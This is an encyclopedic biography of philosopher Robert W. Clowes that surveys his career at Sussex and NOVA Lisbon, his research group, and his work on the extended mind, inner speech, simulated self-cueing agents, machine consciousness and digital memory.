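# Robert W. Clowes: career and research from Sussex to NOVA University Lisbon

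## From Sussex to Lisbon: training, posts and research group

Robert W. Clowes is a philosopher of mind and cognitive science. He received his doctorate from the University of Sussex in 2008 and has since worked at NOVA University Lisbon, mainly in its institute of philosophy, IFILNOVA. He studies how human thinking changes when people do part of it with words and tools. He first worked on simulated agents that cue themselves with words. He later wrote about inner speech, machine consciousness, digital memory and the internet, and more recently about large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text to generate written replies to prompts.

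Most of this work belongs to 4E cognitive science, which treats the mind as embodied, embedded, extended and enactive. According to his IFILNOVA profile, *Robert Clowes*, he wants to assess and develop its claims until they clarify how people think and reason in their actual surroundings.

### 4E cognitive science and the extended mind

Cognitive science developed in the second half of the twentieth century around a comparison between the mind and the computer. In this view, the senses take in information, the brain computes over inner symbols, and the muscles carry out the result. Supporters of the 4E approach think this underrates the part that the body and its surroundings play in thinking. A fielder can catch a high ball without calculating where it will land, by running so that the ball seems to rise at a steady rate. The thinking is embodied in the sense that movement replaces some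 of the calculation. A bartender who sets out a differently shaped glass for each drink as the orders come in has less to remember, because the row of glasses records the drinks in order. This is embedded cognition, in which a mind relies on its surroundings. Enactivists, following *The Embodied Mind* (1991) by Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch, hold that a living creature makes sense of its world by acting in it, without first building an inner copy of it. Extended cognition is the stronger claim that things outside the body can be part of a mind rather than merely be useful to it.

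These four ideas do not add up to one theory. A person can accept that the bartender depends on the glasses and still deny that the glasses are part of anyone's mind. Many enactivists want to do without inner representations (states in the head that stand for things in the world), while most defenders of the extended mind keep them. In *Representation Redux*, Clowes and Dina Mendonça, a philosopher at IFILNOVA, ask whether embodied and situated theories still have a use for representation. In *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* (2018), Marcin Miłkowski, Clowes and others treat the Es more as research heuristics than as rival theories. They argue that the Es help scientists look for the parts of a mechanism, some of which lie outside the skull, and that working researchers had already adopted this approach without much controversy.

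In "The Extended Mind" (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued for the strong claim that outside resources in current use can be part of the thinking process, a position they called active externalism. They start with the computer game Tetris. A player can check whether a falling block will fit a gap by rotating it in imagination, which takes about a second, or by pressing a button to rotate it on the screen, which takes about a third of a second. Good players often press the button to find out whether the block fits. If a chip in the player's head rotated the block, nobody would hesitate to call the process thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no reason not to call it thinking when part of it happens on a screen. Philosophers call this reasoning the parity principle.

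Clark and Chalmers use the case of Otto to extend their argument from thinking to belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he needs to know in a notebook he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address, and goes there too. Most people would agree that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it, because the belief was stored in her memory. Clark and Chalmers want to say the same of Otto before he opens the notebook. The entry, together with his wish to see the exhibition, explains why he walks to 53rd Street. If he had written down a different street, he would have gone there instead.

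Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto has a belief about the address before he reads it, because he uses his notebook as Inga uses her memory, without thinking about it. One could object that he believes only that the address is in the notebook, and comes to believe the rest when he reads it. They reply that this adds a step that explains nothing, and that nobody describes Inga as believing only that the address is in her memory.

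On this view, only some of the things within a person's reach count as part of their mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he always has it with him, rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant, can easily get at its contents, and trusts them without checking. Clark and Chalmers add that each entry is there because he consciously accepted it earlier, though they are unsure whether belief requires this.

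Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that a thing can be closely coupled to a mind without being part of it. They add that ink marks mean something only because people read them that way, whereas thoughts have meaning without a reader. Robert Rupert argues that the embedded view explains the same facts more simply, by saying that Otto has a poor memory and a good notebook. Human memory also has features that a notebook lacks, such as the way new learning interferes with old. Defenders answer that parity never required such detailed resemblance. Much then depends on how coarsely one may describe what memory does. The notebook qualifies if memory is described as stored information that guides action on demand, but not if it is described in the finer terms that memory psychologists use. The case of Otto cannot by itself settle which description matters.

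A paper notebook is also a simple example, because Otto wrote every line in it and the lines don't change. An online service holds text that other people wrote, ranks what it shows and may change overnight. In much of his later work, Clowes examines what happens to the argument when a service like this replaces the notebook.

### Keele, Middlesex and Sussex

Clowes came to philosophy of mind through literature and computing. According to his CV on Ciência Vitae, the Portuguese platform for researchers' CVs, he finished a dual honours degree in English and philosophy at Keele University in 1994 with an upper second. Two years later he took a master's in applied informatics at Middlesex University, with a thesis on artificial intelligence and music. He received his doctorate from Sussex in 2008, in the cognitive science programme with a specialism in philosophy. His doctoral thesis, *Beyond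 Situated Action*, draws on the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky for a theory of how people internalise language and think with it.

Clowes taught at Sussex for years before he received his doctorate. According to his CV, he was a university teacher and a psychology tutor in 2004–05, then Tutorial Fellow in the Philosophy of Cognitive Science from autumn 2005 until July 2010. In 2007 the university commended him for ranking in the top 5% in its teaching review.

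Clowes's CV also lists a research visit to the SKAI lab at the University of Skövde in Sweden, from October 2003 to the end of January 2004. The CV is the only source for these dates, so they deserve some caution. His paper with the Skövde cognitive scientist Tom Ziemke and others, on what robot models can do for cognitive science, did not come out until 2011.

### The move to Lisbon

Clowes moved from Sussex to Lisbon gradually. He lists a research post at IFILNOVA from 2008 to 2020, a postdoctoral post at NOVA from January 2010 to January 2016, and a visiting research post at Sussex from October 2010 to September 2016. He was therefore still teaching at Sussex during the first two years of his IFILNOVA post, and he kept a formal tie to Sussex for six years after the teaching ended. The University of Sussex's *Research Fellows* still lists him as a tutorial fellow and visiting research fellow,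 although by his own dates both posts are over.

His postdoctoral project, "The Virtuality Approach to Mind", was about virtualism, the attempt to understand conscious experience by comparing it with virtual reality. The Fundação para a Ciência e a Tecnologia (FCT), Portugal's public funder of science, paid for it. Clowes gives its dates as January 2011 to January 2019, and by those dates the project continued for three years after the post ended. In April 2018, he chaired the organising committee of a Lisbon workshop on virtualism, presence and the self.

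A second FCT project, which started within a month of the first, was also about the self, and Clowes kept publishing on the topic long after the project ended. In 2018 he and Klaus Gärtner, a philosopher then at the University of Lisbon, published "The Pre-reflective Situational Self", on the sense of self that people have before they reflect on themselves. In the same year Clowes wrote a chapter reconsidering the theory that schizophrenia disturbs a person's basic sense of being the one who has their experiences. The chapter uses predictive processing, a theory on which the brain constantly guesses at its input and corrects the guesses. With later grants he worked on the philosophy of natural science and medical AI, before leading two projects on generative AI.

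| Dates | Project | Funder |
|---|---|---|
| January 2011 – January 2019 | The Virtuality Approach to Mind | FCT |
| February 2011 – July 2014 | The Cognitive Foundations of the Self | FCT |
| October 2018 – September 2022 | Emergence in the Natural Sciences | FCT |
| April 2021 – March 2024 | Argumentation-driven explainable AI for digital medicine | FCT |
| January 2024 – December 2025 | Human cognitive flourishing and generative AI (GENAI) | NOVA's School of Social Sciences and Humanities |
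| From March 2025, for 12 months | (Digital) Companionship in the Digital Age | Notre Dame–IBM Technology Ethics Lab |

Clowes's CV lists him as principal investigator of GENAI. It does not list the companionship grant, but IFILNOVA's *(Digital) Companionship in the Digital Age* puts the grant's budget at $60,000 and lists Kesavan Thanagopal of the University of Notre Dame as co-investigator.

According to his CV, Clowes began teaching in Lisbon in 2018 with a course in the philosophy of science. He taught philosophy of mind in 2019 and again from 2020. From 2021 he also taught "Mind, Self and 21st Century Technology", an undergraduate course taught in English about how deep reliance on smartphones, social media and AI affects people's sense of self. IFILNOVA gives his university title as invited auxiliary professor. He sat on the institute's scientific committee from 2017 to 2019, and in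 2019 he won the Santander prize for the internationalisation of research from NOVA's School of Social Sciences and Humanities. In October 2022 Matteo Wong interviewed him for *The Atlantic* about chess cheats and how hard it is to tell a human's moves from a computer's.

By May 2026 Clowes had a second affiliation, at the Institute for Philosophy II of Ruhr University Bochum in Germany. The only evidence for this post is CFUL's *Artificial Creativity in Theory and Practice* (2026), the programme of a University of Lisbon conference where he gave a keynote, which also lists his Lisbon research group. Eight months earlier, the programme of Instituto de Filosofia da Universidade do Porto's *Workshop “(En)Active Minds and AI”* (2025) listed only NOVA. The CFUL biography also confirms that he leads the project on companion AI, and it mentions a book in progress on the cognitive ecology of generative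 AI. In this literature, a cognitive ecology is the set of tools, people and practices within which someone thinks.

### The Lisbon Mind, Cognition and Knowledge Group

The research group that Clowes coordinates was formerly called the Lisbon Mind and Reasoning Group. Gärtner lists himself in his Ciência Vitae CV as a founding member from September 2013. Over the following years, he records regular talks at the group's "RIP" meetings (presumably for research in progress), a reading group on models of mind in 2017, and a July 2018 workshop with the Australian philosopher Richard Menary on enculturation, the way cultural practices such as writing reshape what a brain can do. The group still used the old name in October 2021, when Cortês (2021) gave the talk *The Arrow of Time and Free Will* at its seminar. Clowes uses the new name for a February 2023 workshop, so the change probably happened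 between those dates.

When the group added "Knowledge" to its name, it also took on a good deal of epistemology. IFILNOVA describes the group as a section of ArgLab, the Laboratory of Argumentation, Cognition and Language, which is one of the institute's five laboratories, and lists three lines of research. The line on epistemology includes contextualism, the view that the standards for knowing something shift with the situation, and hinge epistemology, which studies the commitments people must hold fixed before they can inquire into anything else. It also includes knowledge that people have with and through digital technology. Another line, on philosophy of mind and cognitive science, covers consciousness, emotion, representation, predictive processing and the self, with 4E research as a special interest. The third line, on technology and mind, is closest to Clowes's own recent work and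 covers how the internet and AI shape human thinking. One of its main strands is the mind-technology problem, a label for the questions new technology raises in the philosophy of mind, such as whether a device can be part of a self.

IFILNOVA names Gärtner, Inês Hipólito, Paul Smart, Francisco Caramelo, João Mourão and Rita Lobo on the group's page. IFILNOVA's *Collaborators*, a staff list from May 2026, lists Smart, Gärtner and Hipólito as research fellows, Caramelo as a doctoral candidate, Lobo as a master's student and Clowes as coordinator. Clowes does not appear in *Integrated Members*, the institute's list of directors, professors and appointed fellows, as it stood in March 2026. The group thus seems to consist largely of people who have their main posts elsewhere or have yet to find one.

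Clowes has used the group mainly to bring people to Lisbon. In February 2023 he co-organised a workshop on the epistemic and ethical side of the mind-technology problem with Judith Simon, a philosopher who works on the ethics of information technology. Georg Theiner, Smart, Gärtner and Gloria Andrada also took part, and Clowes spoke on AI as a new cognitive ecology. A two-day event on human agency and the self, with the philosopher of technology Mark Coeckelbergh, followed in April. Clowes's paper there had "self-regulation" and "generative AI" in its title, linking a theme from his Sussex years to a technology that had been in the public eye for a few months. Since then the group has shared events with the GENAI project, including IFILNOVA's two-day meeting *Cognitive Ecologies, Values, and Disruptive Technologies*, which Clowes organised with Andrada and David Spurrett.

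It is unclear whether the group still has a formal place in ArgLab. In June 2026 the institute's profile of Clowes still listed him as the group's coordinator and the group as one of the laboratory's three sub-sections. By December 2026, IFILNOVA's *ArgLab* instead divided the laboratory's work into argumentation and public controversy, knowledge and society, and meaning and action, and did not mention the group. This is weak evidence that the group has closed, because the same description also omits the Philosophy of Language and Argumentation Theory group, which had a coordinator among the institute's members in March. IFILNOVA may just have stopped presenting the laboratory by its groups. The group's name was in use not long before, when it was listed as a host of IFILNOVA's *Themes from Thomas Grundmann's work*, a workshop on a Cologne epistemologist that drew on the institute's 2025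 funding.

### Collaborators

Clowes writes with other people more often than many philosophers do, and his co-authors changed with his research questions. At Sussex they came mostly from AI and the science of consciousness. He presented "Scaffolding Cognition with Words" with Anthony Morse at a robotics workshop in 2005. That year he also began to organise and edit work on machine consciousness with Ron Chrisley and Steve Torrance, and they continued to work together into the following decade. In 2008 he and the neuroscientist Anil Seth published a paper on what building artificial systems can contribute to a science of consciousness. Chrisley is the main link between Clowes's work at Sussex and his work in Lisbon. They published "Virtualist Representation" together in 2012, by which time Clowes was in Lisbon on the virtuality grant, and Chrisley was an invited speaker at the Lisbon symposium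 on the mind-technology problem in 2021.

In Lisbon, Clowes's collaborations became more philosophical. Gärtner has been his most frequent collaborator there. He spent part of his doctorate in Canberra under Chalmers, who co-wrote the Otto paper, and received the degree from NOVA in 2014. He and Clowes have written on radical enactivism, the self, mind uploading and the nature of cognition, and they edited *The Mind-Technology Problem* (2021) with Hipólito. Mendonça worked with Clowes on representation. Andrada and Clowes wrote a 2022 paper on mental depth, roughly the question of how much lies behind what a mind does on the surface. Clowes, Andrada and Smart wrote two more papers on transparency, a term that covers both how users stop noticing a familiar tool and how well people can see how an AI system works.

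Smart's work with Clowes began earlier, with research about the internet. In 2017, they and Richard Heersmink, a philosopher of technology, published *Minds Online*, a 232-page monograph on what the web means for theories of mind, and a chapter on the cognitive ecology of the internet. Smart and Clowes have kept working together since. For one of the GENAI workshops, which they organised with the philosopher Nuno Venturinha, IFILNOVA announced "Digital Andy", an LLM that draws on the collected writings of Andy Clark, who was one of the speakers.

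## Language, inner speech and machine consciousness

Clowes's doctoral thesis is titled *Beyond Situated Action: A Neo-Vygotskian Theory of Thinking and Language Internalisation*. Situated action is behaviour that an agent works out as it goes along by responding to its immediate surroundings. The idea explains a good deal, including how a fielder catches a ball, but it is less useful for explaining how people plan a journey or talk themselves out of a bad idea, because what they are thinking about is not there to respond to. Clowes looked for an explanation in language, particularly in what happens when people start to use on themselves the words that others have used on them.

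### Vygotsky on speech for oneself

Young children often talk aloud while they draw or play, apparently to nobody. Morin (2009), in *Inner Speech and Consciousness*, calls this private speech and says that children use it to regulate what they do. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget thought it was a sign of immaturity and faded as children learned to take a listener's point of view. Vygotsky, by contrast, thought that children first meet words as other people's instructions, questions and warnings, then say such things to themselves aloud, and finally say them silently.

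Vygotsky noticed that children talked to themselves more when he put an obstacle in their way, for example by withholding a pencil they needed. In one case, a five-year-old was drawing a tram when the pencil broke. The child muttered "It's broken", picked up some watercolours and painted a broken tram, so the remark seems to have changed the plan.

If Vygotsky is right, learning a language helps a child think as well as communicate. This conflicts with the view of the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that people think in the brain's own inner code and use languages such as English or Russian mainly to communicate the results. But it isn't obvious why hearing their own words should help speakers think, as Vygotsky's account implies, since they already have the information they put into those words.

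### Agents that cue themselves with words

In 2005 Clowes and Morse tackled this puzzle with a simulation in *Scaffolding Cognition with Words*. Scaffolding, an idea they take from the psychologist Jerome Bruner, is outside support that lets a learner do what it could not yet do alone. Each agent moves a window over a two-dimensional screen of geometric shapes. In each game it has to find a shape, grab it and carry it to the top, bottom, left or right of the screen. The agent receives a "word" giving the direction at the start and then only intermittently, so it sometimes has to act without it.

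A small neural network controls each agent. Its 50 inputs connect directly to its 14 outputs. Nine of the outputs are actions: moving up, down, left or right, widening or closing the window, grabbing, dropping, and changing how the window samples the image. The other five are words. Of the inputs, 27 carry the image, as a three-by-three grid in red, green and blue, and five carry words. Four more give the agent's two position coordinates, whether it is at the edge of the screen, and whether it is holding something. The last 14 copy the network's own outputs from the previous step, which serves as a simple memory.

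Clowes and Morse produced the agents with a genetic algorithm, which tests many networks, keeps the better ones and makes new networks from them with random changes. An agent scored one point in a game for every time step that a shape spent in the right area, and its fitness was the product of its scores in the four games. Because the scores were multiplied, an agent that ignored one command did no better than an agent that never moved. Suppose one agent scored 20 in three games and 0 in the fourth, while another scored 5 in all four. The first would have a fitness of 0 and the second 625, although adding the scores would have put the first ahead by 60 to 20.

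Clowes and Morse then gave some agents a loop that sent their output words straight into the word inputs that also received outside commands. When one of these agents produced "left", it got the same signal as if the experimenters had sent "left". In one condition the loop was always on, and in another the agent could switch it on and off with an extra output. They compared these agents with control agents that had no loop.

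The control agents had access to what they had just "said", because their last words were among the 14 copied outputs, but they lacked the loop that brought those words in through the same inputs as the commands. An agent that has evolved to go left on the command "left" can reuse that response if its own "left" arrives through those inputs. One possible answer to the puzzle about mechanism is therefore that hearing one's own words can help by triggering responses that other people's words have already built up.

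The agents with a loop reached high fitness in far fewer generations than the control agents. They typically did well in at least three of the four games and often in all four, which the control agents did not do reliably. In all conditions, an agent that got better at one game usually got worse at another.

The switch was usually off in early generations and usually on in later ones. Clowes and Morse suppose that the loop only adds noise until an agent responds properly to the commands, and becomes useful after that. They report that performance dipped at around 200 generations, which they attribute to the loop coming into use. Every agent with a switch that evolved past 1,000 generations used its loop. The pattern fits Vygotsky's view that people use words with each other before they use them in their own thinking.

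Clowes and Morse tested whether the loop helped only by giving the agents more memory. They reran the control condition with five extra outputs that fed back into five extra inputs. These agents did only slightly better than the ordinary control agents and much worse than the agents with the loop, so extra memory units alone are unlikely to explain the advantage.

It does not rule out a more specific kind of memory. Because the command comes and goes, an agent that repeats "left" to itself keeps the command available where it is needed. The extra units could in principle have done the same job, but evolution would have had to find a use for them from scratch. It also had more connections to tune, with 1,045 in the enlarged network, if every input feeds every output, against 700 in the standard one. Clowes and Morse do not report a test in which the command stays on throughout the game, which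 would be useful. If the control agents then caught up, the loop would look more like a way of holding on to an instruction and less like the beginnings of verbal thought.

Clowes and Morse also don't give the number of runs or a statistical test, although they call the effects significant, and they leave out the data from the extra-memory control for lack of space. The experiment is best read as showing that self-cueing can help a simple agent. It is weaker evidence about children, because the agents changed over generations rather than learning within one life, as a child does, and the experimenters gave them ready-made words. Clowes and Morse call the link to children an analogy, and planned to build a more developmental version.

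### From shared symbols to inner speech

Other researchers were already studying how artificial agents could come to share words. Luc Steels's *Language Re-Entrance and the 'Inner Voice'* (2003) describes robots that play guessing games about a scene in front of them. One robot says a word for an object, and the other has to identify the object. Each robot keeps a score for every pairing of word and meaning, and is more likely to use pairings that have worked before. This use makes those pairings more likely to succeed again, until one word becomes dominant. In one simulation this happened in a population that grew to 1,500 agents.

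Some cognitive scientists say that robots that learn names through guessing games have "semiotic symbols", meaning signs that connect a word, a category and things in the world through use. An ordinary computer program, by contrast, handles symbols purely by their form, and people have to interpret them. In *Semiotic symbols and the missing theory of thinking* (2007), Clowes compares the two kinds of symbol and concludes that semiotic symbols still cannot explain what symbols do in cognition. A robot that has learned to name the red block can get another robot to pick it out, for example, but has no use for the name once the game is over. Clowes's alternative, based on Vygotsky, describes how a symbol that first coordinates several agents comes to play a part in one agent's own thinking.

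The self-cueing agents are a very limited example of this change of role, since their words only trigger behaviour that the experimenters' commands would have triggered anyway. People use words to do much more, such as comparing two plans or asking themselves what went wrong.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inner Speech* describes inner speech, in deliberately neutral terms, as a mental phenomenon that is tied to a natural language and often open to introspection. In *A self-regulation model of inner speech* (2007), a version of which he had presented at a conference the year before, Clowes disagreed with Steels's theory of how language becomes inner speech. Both explain inner speech with a loop from speaking to hearing, but they give the loop different functions.

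Steels added the loop to his agents because they had trouble developing grammar. Suppose they have words but no word order or case endings, and a speaker says "push red block green block". A listener who can't see the scene can't tell which block did the pushing. In Steels's model, the speaker runs the sentence through its own comprehension system, detects the two readings, and invents a marker to separate them. The listener finds the same ambiguity and can work out what the marker is for. In his simulations, populations of these agents developed a shared set of case markers. Steels concludes that inner speech is a by-product of the machinery for learning and using public language.

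Clowes objects that inner speech does more than check the grammar of a sentence before someone says it. In his self-regulation model, it also directs attention and shapes a person's actions as they happen. The loop changes what the agent says next in Steels's simulations, but what the agent does next in Clowes's experiment with Morse.

Steels's full proposal makes the contrast less sharp. He also thinks that people can use the loop to rehearse conversations, criticise their own ideas and build a sense of self. But he treats these as later uses of a system that exists for communication, and his simulations do not include them. He and Clowes still disagree about which use is basic. Vygotsky's observation that children talk to themselves more when a task gets harder supports Clowes's view, because the children were trying to finish a drawing and had no doubtful sentence to repair.

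Later research has taken the self-regulation idea seriously. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Inner Speech* describes a proposal that inner speech is a cognitive tool that improves performance on various tasks by letting people regulate themselves through language. Roboticists were slower to take up the idea. *Developing Self-Awareness in Robots via Inner Speech* (Chella, Pipitone and colleagues, 2020), published fifteen years after the experiment with Morse, states that robotics research generally does not deal with inner speech.

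Clowes also makes the bolder claim that, because inner speech helps control attention, studying what it does should be central to explaining how human consciousness develops and what it is like. It is easy to accept that inner speech helps control attention. Someone looking for their keys who mutters "kitchen table" will probably see the kitchen differently for a moment. This shows that inner speech can influence experience, but not how much of experience depends on it. Babies presumably have experiences before they have any words. Steels assumed that all normal people hear an inner voice almost constantly, while the encyclopedia says only that many people report one. If some people have little inner speech, Clowes's theory needs another explanation of what organises their experience.

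### Machine consciousness

Clowes worked on inner speech and had a broader interest in machine consciousness. With Chrisley and Torrance, he edited the *Proceedings of the Symposium on Next Generation Approaches to Machine Consciousness* (2005) for the Society for the Study of Artificial Intelligence and the Simulation of Behaviour (AISB), a British learned society. The symposium took place at the University of Hertfordshire that April.

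*Next-generation approaches to machine consciousness*, the overview Chrisley, Clowes and Torrance wrote for the meeting, distinguishes a weak form of machine consciousness research from a strong one. Researchers who pursue the weak form build models of conscious states to understand them better, and need not suppose that the models feel anything. Those who pursue the strong form want to build a system that really has experiences. The experiment with Morse fits the weak form at most, since Clowes and Morse never suggest that their agents are aware of anything.

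Many of the papers at the 2005 meeting were about imagination. A robot can learn to predict what its sensors would register if it made a certain movement. If it then treats the prediction as its current input and predicts again, it can simulate a series of movements without making them. This design is close to that of the self-cueing agents, with predicted sensations in place of words. Some researchers at the meeting thought that consciousness consists in an inner world of this kind. Chrisley and colleagues found it hard to say exactly why imagination should be essential to consciousness.

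Chrisley and colleagues were more hopeful about the strong form than Clowes would be a few years later. They describe an "engineering" attitude, common in the field, according to which researchers have succeeded once a machine does the kinds of things that people need consciousness to do. Such a machine might still feel nothing, but they reply that this possibility may stop making sense to people who have built and dealt with such machines. Even if that happened, it would prove little by itself, because people might change their minds just from getting used to the machines.

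The overview also discusses the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's warning that researchers should not even start on artificial consciousness, because a conscious being can suffer. Chrisley and colleagues find this too strict, since children will also suffer and nobody thinks this forbids people from having them. They concede that artificial minds might differ from children in deep and unpredictable ways.

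The three editors followed the meeting with a special issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2007, which included Clowes's paper on inner speech. They also had their contributors review a rival collection for the issue. The resulting review was *Assessing Artificial Consciousness*, by Aleksander, Awret and colleagues.

In 2008 Clowes took a clearer position on what the field was good for. Strong projects often start from axioms, a list of conditions that a conscious system must meet. Igor Aleksander and Barry Dunmall proposed such a list in 2003, and according to the 2005 overview, many researchers found it helpful. In *Axioms, properties and criteria*, Clowes and Seth argue against using axioms as a plan for building a conscious artefact, because a strong project needs a mature theory of consciousness and there isn't one. If the list is wrong, a machine can satisfy every item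 on it and researchers will still learn nothing about consciousness.

Clowes and Seth think that building systems is most useful for developing theory. Models can show what a proposed mechanism can and cannot do, and can turn a loose description of experience into a criterion stated in terms of mechanisms. For example, someone watching a red ball sees its colour and movement together, as a unified experience. The word "unity" is too vague to build from, so a modeller can define a measure of how strongly the parts of a network depend on one another, build networks that differ in this respect, and see what else changes. If another feature of experience turns out to need the same mechanism, two properties that seemed separate may have one explanation.

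Seth developed this case alone in *The strength of weak artificial consciousness*. He accepts there that strong artificial consciousness is possible in principle but says that nobody has credibly shown it. More recently, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he has argued for tying consciousness to life. The 2008 argument does not depend on that view, because someone who expects conscious machines one day can still agree that models are now more useful for testing theories than for creating minds.

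Another AISB meeting took place in York in April 2011. *Impressions and Links from AISB 2011*, an attendee's account (Laub, 2011), shows that the speakers still disagreed about a lot. Torrance asked whether a superintelligent AI would have to be conscious, and whether its interests would then outrank those of humans. Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher, argued that people should value humanity over robots and stay responsible for the machines they make. According to Laub, some in the audience thought this sounded like keeping conscious beings as slaves. Chrisley and Clowes edited selected papers from the meeting for the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness* in 2012.

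### Virtualism and the need for representation

In *Virtualist representation*, a paper on human experience in the same 2012 issue, Clowes and Chrisley argue that virtualism's comparison between consciousness and virtual reality is worth saving, but that those who use it have drawn opposite lessons from it.

The Finnish neuroscientist Antti Revonsuo has described consciousness as a virtual world that the brain generates. Clowes and Chrisley call the extreme form of this idea presentational virtualism. In this view, experience is indirect, because people are aware of an inner model rather than the world itself, and inactive, because the model is simply presented to them.

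Enactive virtualists start from another feature of virtual reality: the computer does not have to draw the whole scene at once. The philosopher Alva Noë has compared seeing to reading a newspaper online. The whole paper seems to be there, though the computer fetches only the page the reader opens. Similarly, someone in a crowded room seems to see all of it in detail because they can look at any part of it whenever they like. On this view, experience is direct, depends on action, and does not need a picture of the room in the head.

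Clowes and Chrisley develop a position between these two, which they call virtualist representationalism. They keep inner representations but make action central. They deny that the brain must hold a detailed snapshot of the entire visual field for vision to seem so rich. A brain might, for example, represent a few details along with what would come into view if the eyes moved.

An enactivist will ask what representations add if the ability to look around already explains the richness of experience. The obvious reply is to point to dreams and hallucinations. A dreamer can seem to see a crowded room when there is no room to explore, so something in the brain must be supplying the scene. Enactivists can answer that dreams are less stable and detailed than waking sight, as one would expect if the world normally provides much of that stability and detail. But they still have to explain where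 the content of dreams comes from.

Clowes and Mendonça took up the general question in *Representation Redux*, which also covers dynamicist theories of mind. Dynamicists explain behaviour by how the brain, body and surroundings continuously change one another. Their favourite example is the governor of a steam engine, whose spinning weights rise and close the steam valve as the engine speeds up. This keeps the engine at a steady speed, and saying that the weights represent that speed seems to add nothing. Defenders of representation answer that a governor responds only to the engine's current speed, whereas people also deal with things that are absent or do not exist, which is hard to explain without something in the head that stands in for them.

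Clowes returned to the subject in a 2015 talk, listed on Ciência Vitae, at a Porto workshop on the role of representations in early cognition. His 2017 paper with Gärtner is about radical enactivism, which, according to the abstract on PhilPeople, holds that basic cognition works without representations. This view still allows representations in more advanced thinking, so its scope depends on where basic cognition ends.

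The agents from 2005 show how hard it is to draw that line. When the command "left" is off and an agent produces "left" for itself, the word seems to be a representation, because it stands in for the missing instruction and guides what the agent does. Yet a dynamicist could describe the same agent as activity going round a loop, without leaving out any step in how it works. The argument for calling the word a representation is that this also explains why the loop helps. The agent responds to its own "left" in the same way as to the experimenters' command, so its own word can replace the command.

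## Memory, the internet and the boundaries of the mind

A phone can do much of what Otto's notebook did for him. Suppose Marta has moved to an unfamiliar city. Her phone stores her photographs and the routes she walks, and copies both to a company's servers. When she wants to go back to a café whose name she has forgotten, she finds it in her photographs and follows the map. Since 2012 Clowes has written about how technology like this affects thinking. He sidestepped the question of whether it can be part of a mind in an early conference paper, but addresses it in his later papers.

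### E-memory

In *The Cognitive Integration of E-Memory*, Clowes (2013) defines E-memory as the digital systems and services people use to record, store and access memory traces, and so to add to, reuse or replace their bodily memory systems. The division between E-memory and bodily memory is rough, because people have relied on writing and pictures for thousands of years. For example, Marta's phone replaces a photo album and a paper map, which her memory had already adapted to.

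Clowes picks out four properties of E-memory. Totality is the promise of a complete record. Gordon Bell, a Microsoft researcher, wore a camera that took a picture every few seconds or whenever a face came into view, and he could replay a day from the past year as a sped-up film. Marta's phone records much less, but it also records by default. Practical cognitive incorporability is how readily a device fits into someone's thinking. Marta's phone fits readily into hers because she always has it and hardly thinks about how to use it. Autonomy means that the software sorts, labels and rearranges her photographs without her instructions. Entanglement means that her records are mixed with other people's, as when friends tag the same pictures or strangers edit the same map.

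Photographs and routes seem to help memory in different ways. In an experiment that Clowes discusses, Vaiva Kalnikaitė and colleagues recorded people's days with a camera and GPS, and some weeks later asked them to recall a day using the recordings. People who looked at the photographs tended to say that they remembered the day, while those who looked at their route on a map tended to say that they knew or guessed what had happened. Marta's pictures of the café may therefore bring back an evening there, while the map only lets her work out that she was there.

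Suppose Marta stops learning street names because her phone has them. On the embedded view, her mind now contains less and she relies more on her surroundings. On the extended view, she still knows the streets, but some of her knowledge is in the phone. Clowes uses this difference to argue against the writer Nicholas Carr, who worries that the internet is making people's minds poorer. If the phone is part of Marta's mind, the fact that her brain stores less does not show that she has lost anything. Clowes also doubts that brains stop learning when a device could do the job. Drivers who use a satnav still learn the route, and he later said he learned his way around Lisbon by driving with one.

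This is only a weak argument for the extended view. As Clowes admits, an embedded theorist can also deny that Marta's mind is poorer, much as leaving long division to a calculator need not make anyone a worse thinker. If the battery dies, Marta is lost whichever view is right, although on the extended view the dead battery is something like a temporary brain injury.

Another reason Clowes prefers the extended view is that it lets researchers notice new kinds of thinking system. Deacon Patrick Jones, who lost much of his memory after a brain injury, keeps his notes in software on his phone and tablet and thinks of the software as part of his mind. Clowes suggests that Jones makes more sense as an agent with the software than without it. The philosopher Keith Butler had opposed this way of thinking in 1998. Kourken Michaelian and John Sutton recount his argument in *Distributed Cognition and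 Memory Research*, their introduction to the journal issue that carried Clowes's paper. Butler held that other sciences already study people's surroundings and that psychology has no need to expand into them. A psychologist who agreed with Butler could still study how the software helps Jones manage his life, but would call it a tool rather than part of his mind.

Phones meet two of Clark and Chalmers's conditions, since Marta always has hers and can easily get at its contents. Trust and earlier acceptance are harder conditions to meet. An update might hide her pictures of an old friend, or another user might move the café on the map, and she might never notice. Clowes compares this to tampering with someone's memory. He also imagines a brain implant that suggests cheap places for lunch, with about one in ten suggestions being an unmarked advertisement. Its owner might keep using it but would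 hardly regard it as part of themselves.

If trusting a device makes it part of the mind, then gullible people have larger minds than careful ones, which Clowes calls the paradox of credulity. Requiring that the device also deserve the trust could avoid the paradox, but people's own memories often mislead them, and people still regard those memories as their own. Clowes replies that people are less forgiving when somebody else partly controls what they think. He thinks it would be premature to decide whether E-memory is part of the mind. Totality and incorporability count in favour of including it, and autonomy and entanglement count against.

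### Memory on a company's servers

A company owns the servers that store the copies of Marta's photographs and routes, and it decides how to rank and display them. In *Thinking in the Cloud*, Clowes (2014) responds by setting stricter conditions for being part of a mind. One new condition, taken from the philosopher Kim Sterelny, is that a person must adapt the tool to themselves and adapt their own habits to the tool. Sterelny thinks that most tools support minds without becoming part of them. The London Tube map, for example, is reliable partly because millions of people use it, but for the same reason it is not part of any particular person's mind.

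Clowes thinks this is still too easy to meet. He discusses a version of the Otto story by Harry Halpin, Clark and Michael Wheeler, in which Otto and Inga both use an online map that anyone can edit. Inga finds the museum's entrance closed and marks the new one, and Otto's map changes almost at once. Halpin and colleagues say the two now share a changing cognitive state. Clowes objects that Otto may not know anything has changed, and has little power to check or prevent it. With the paper notebook, he could at least recognise his own handwriting.

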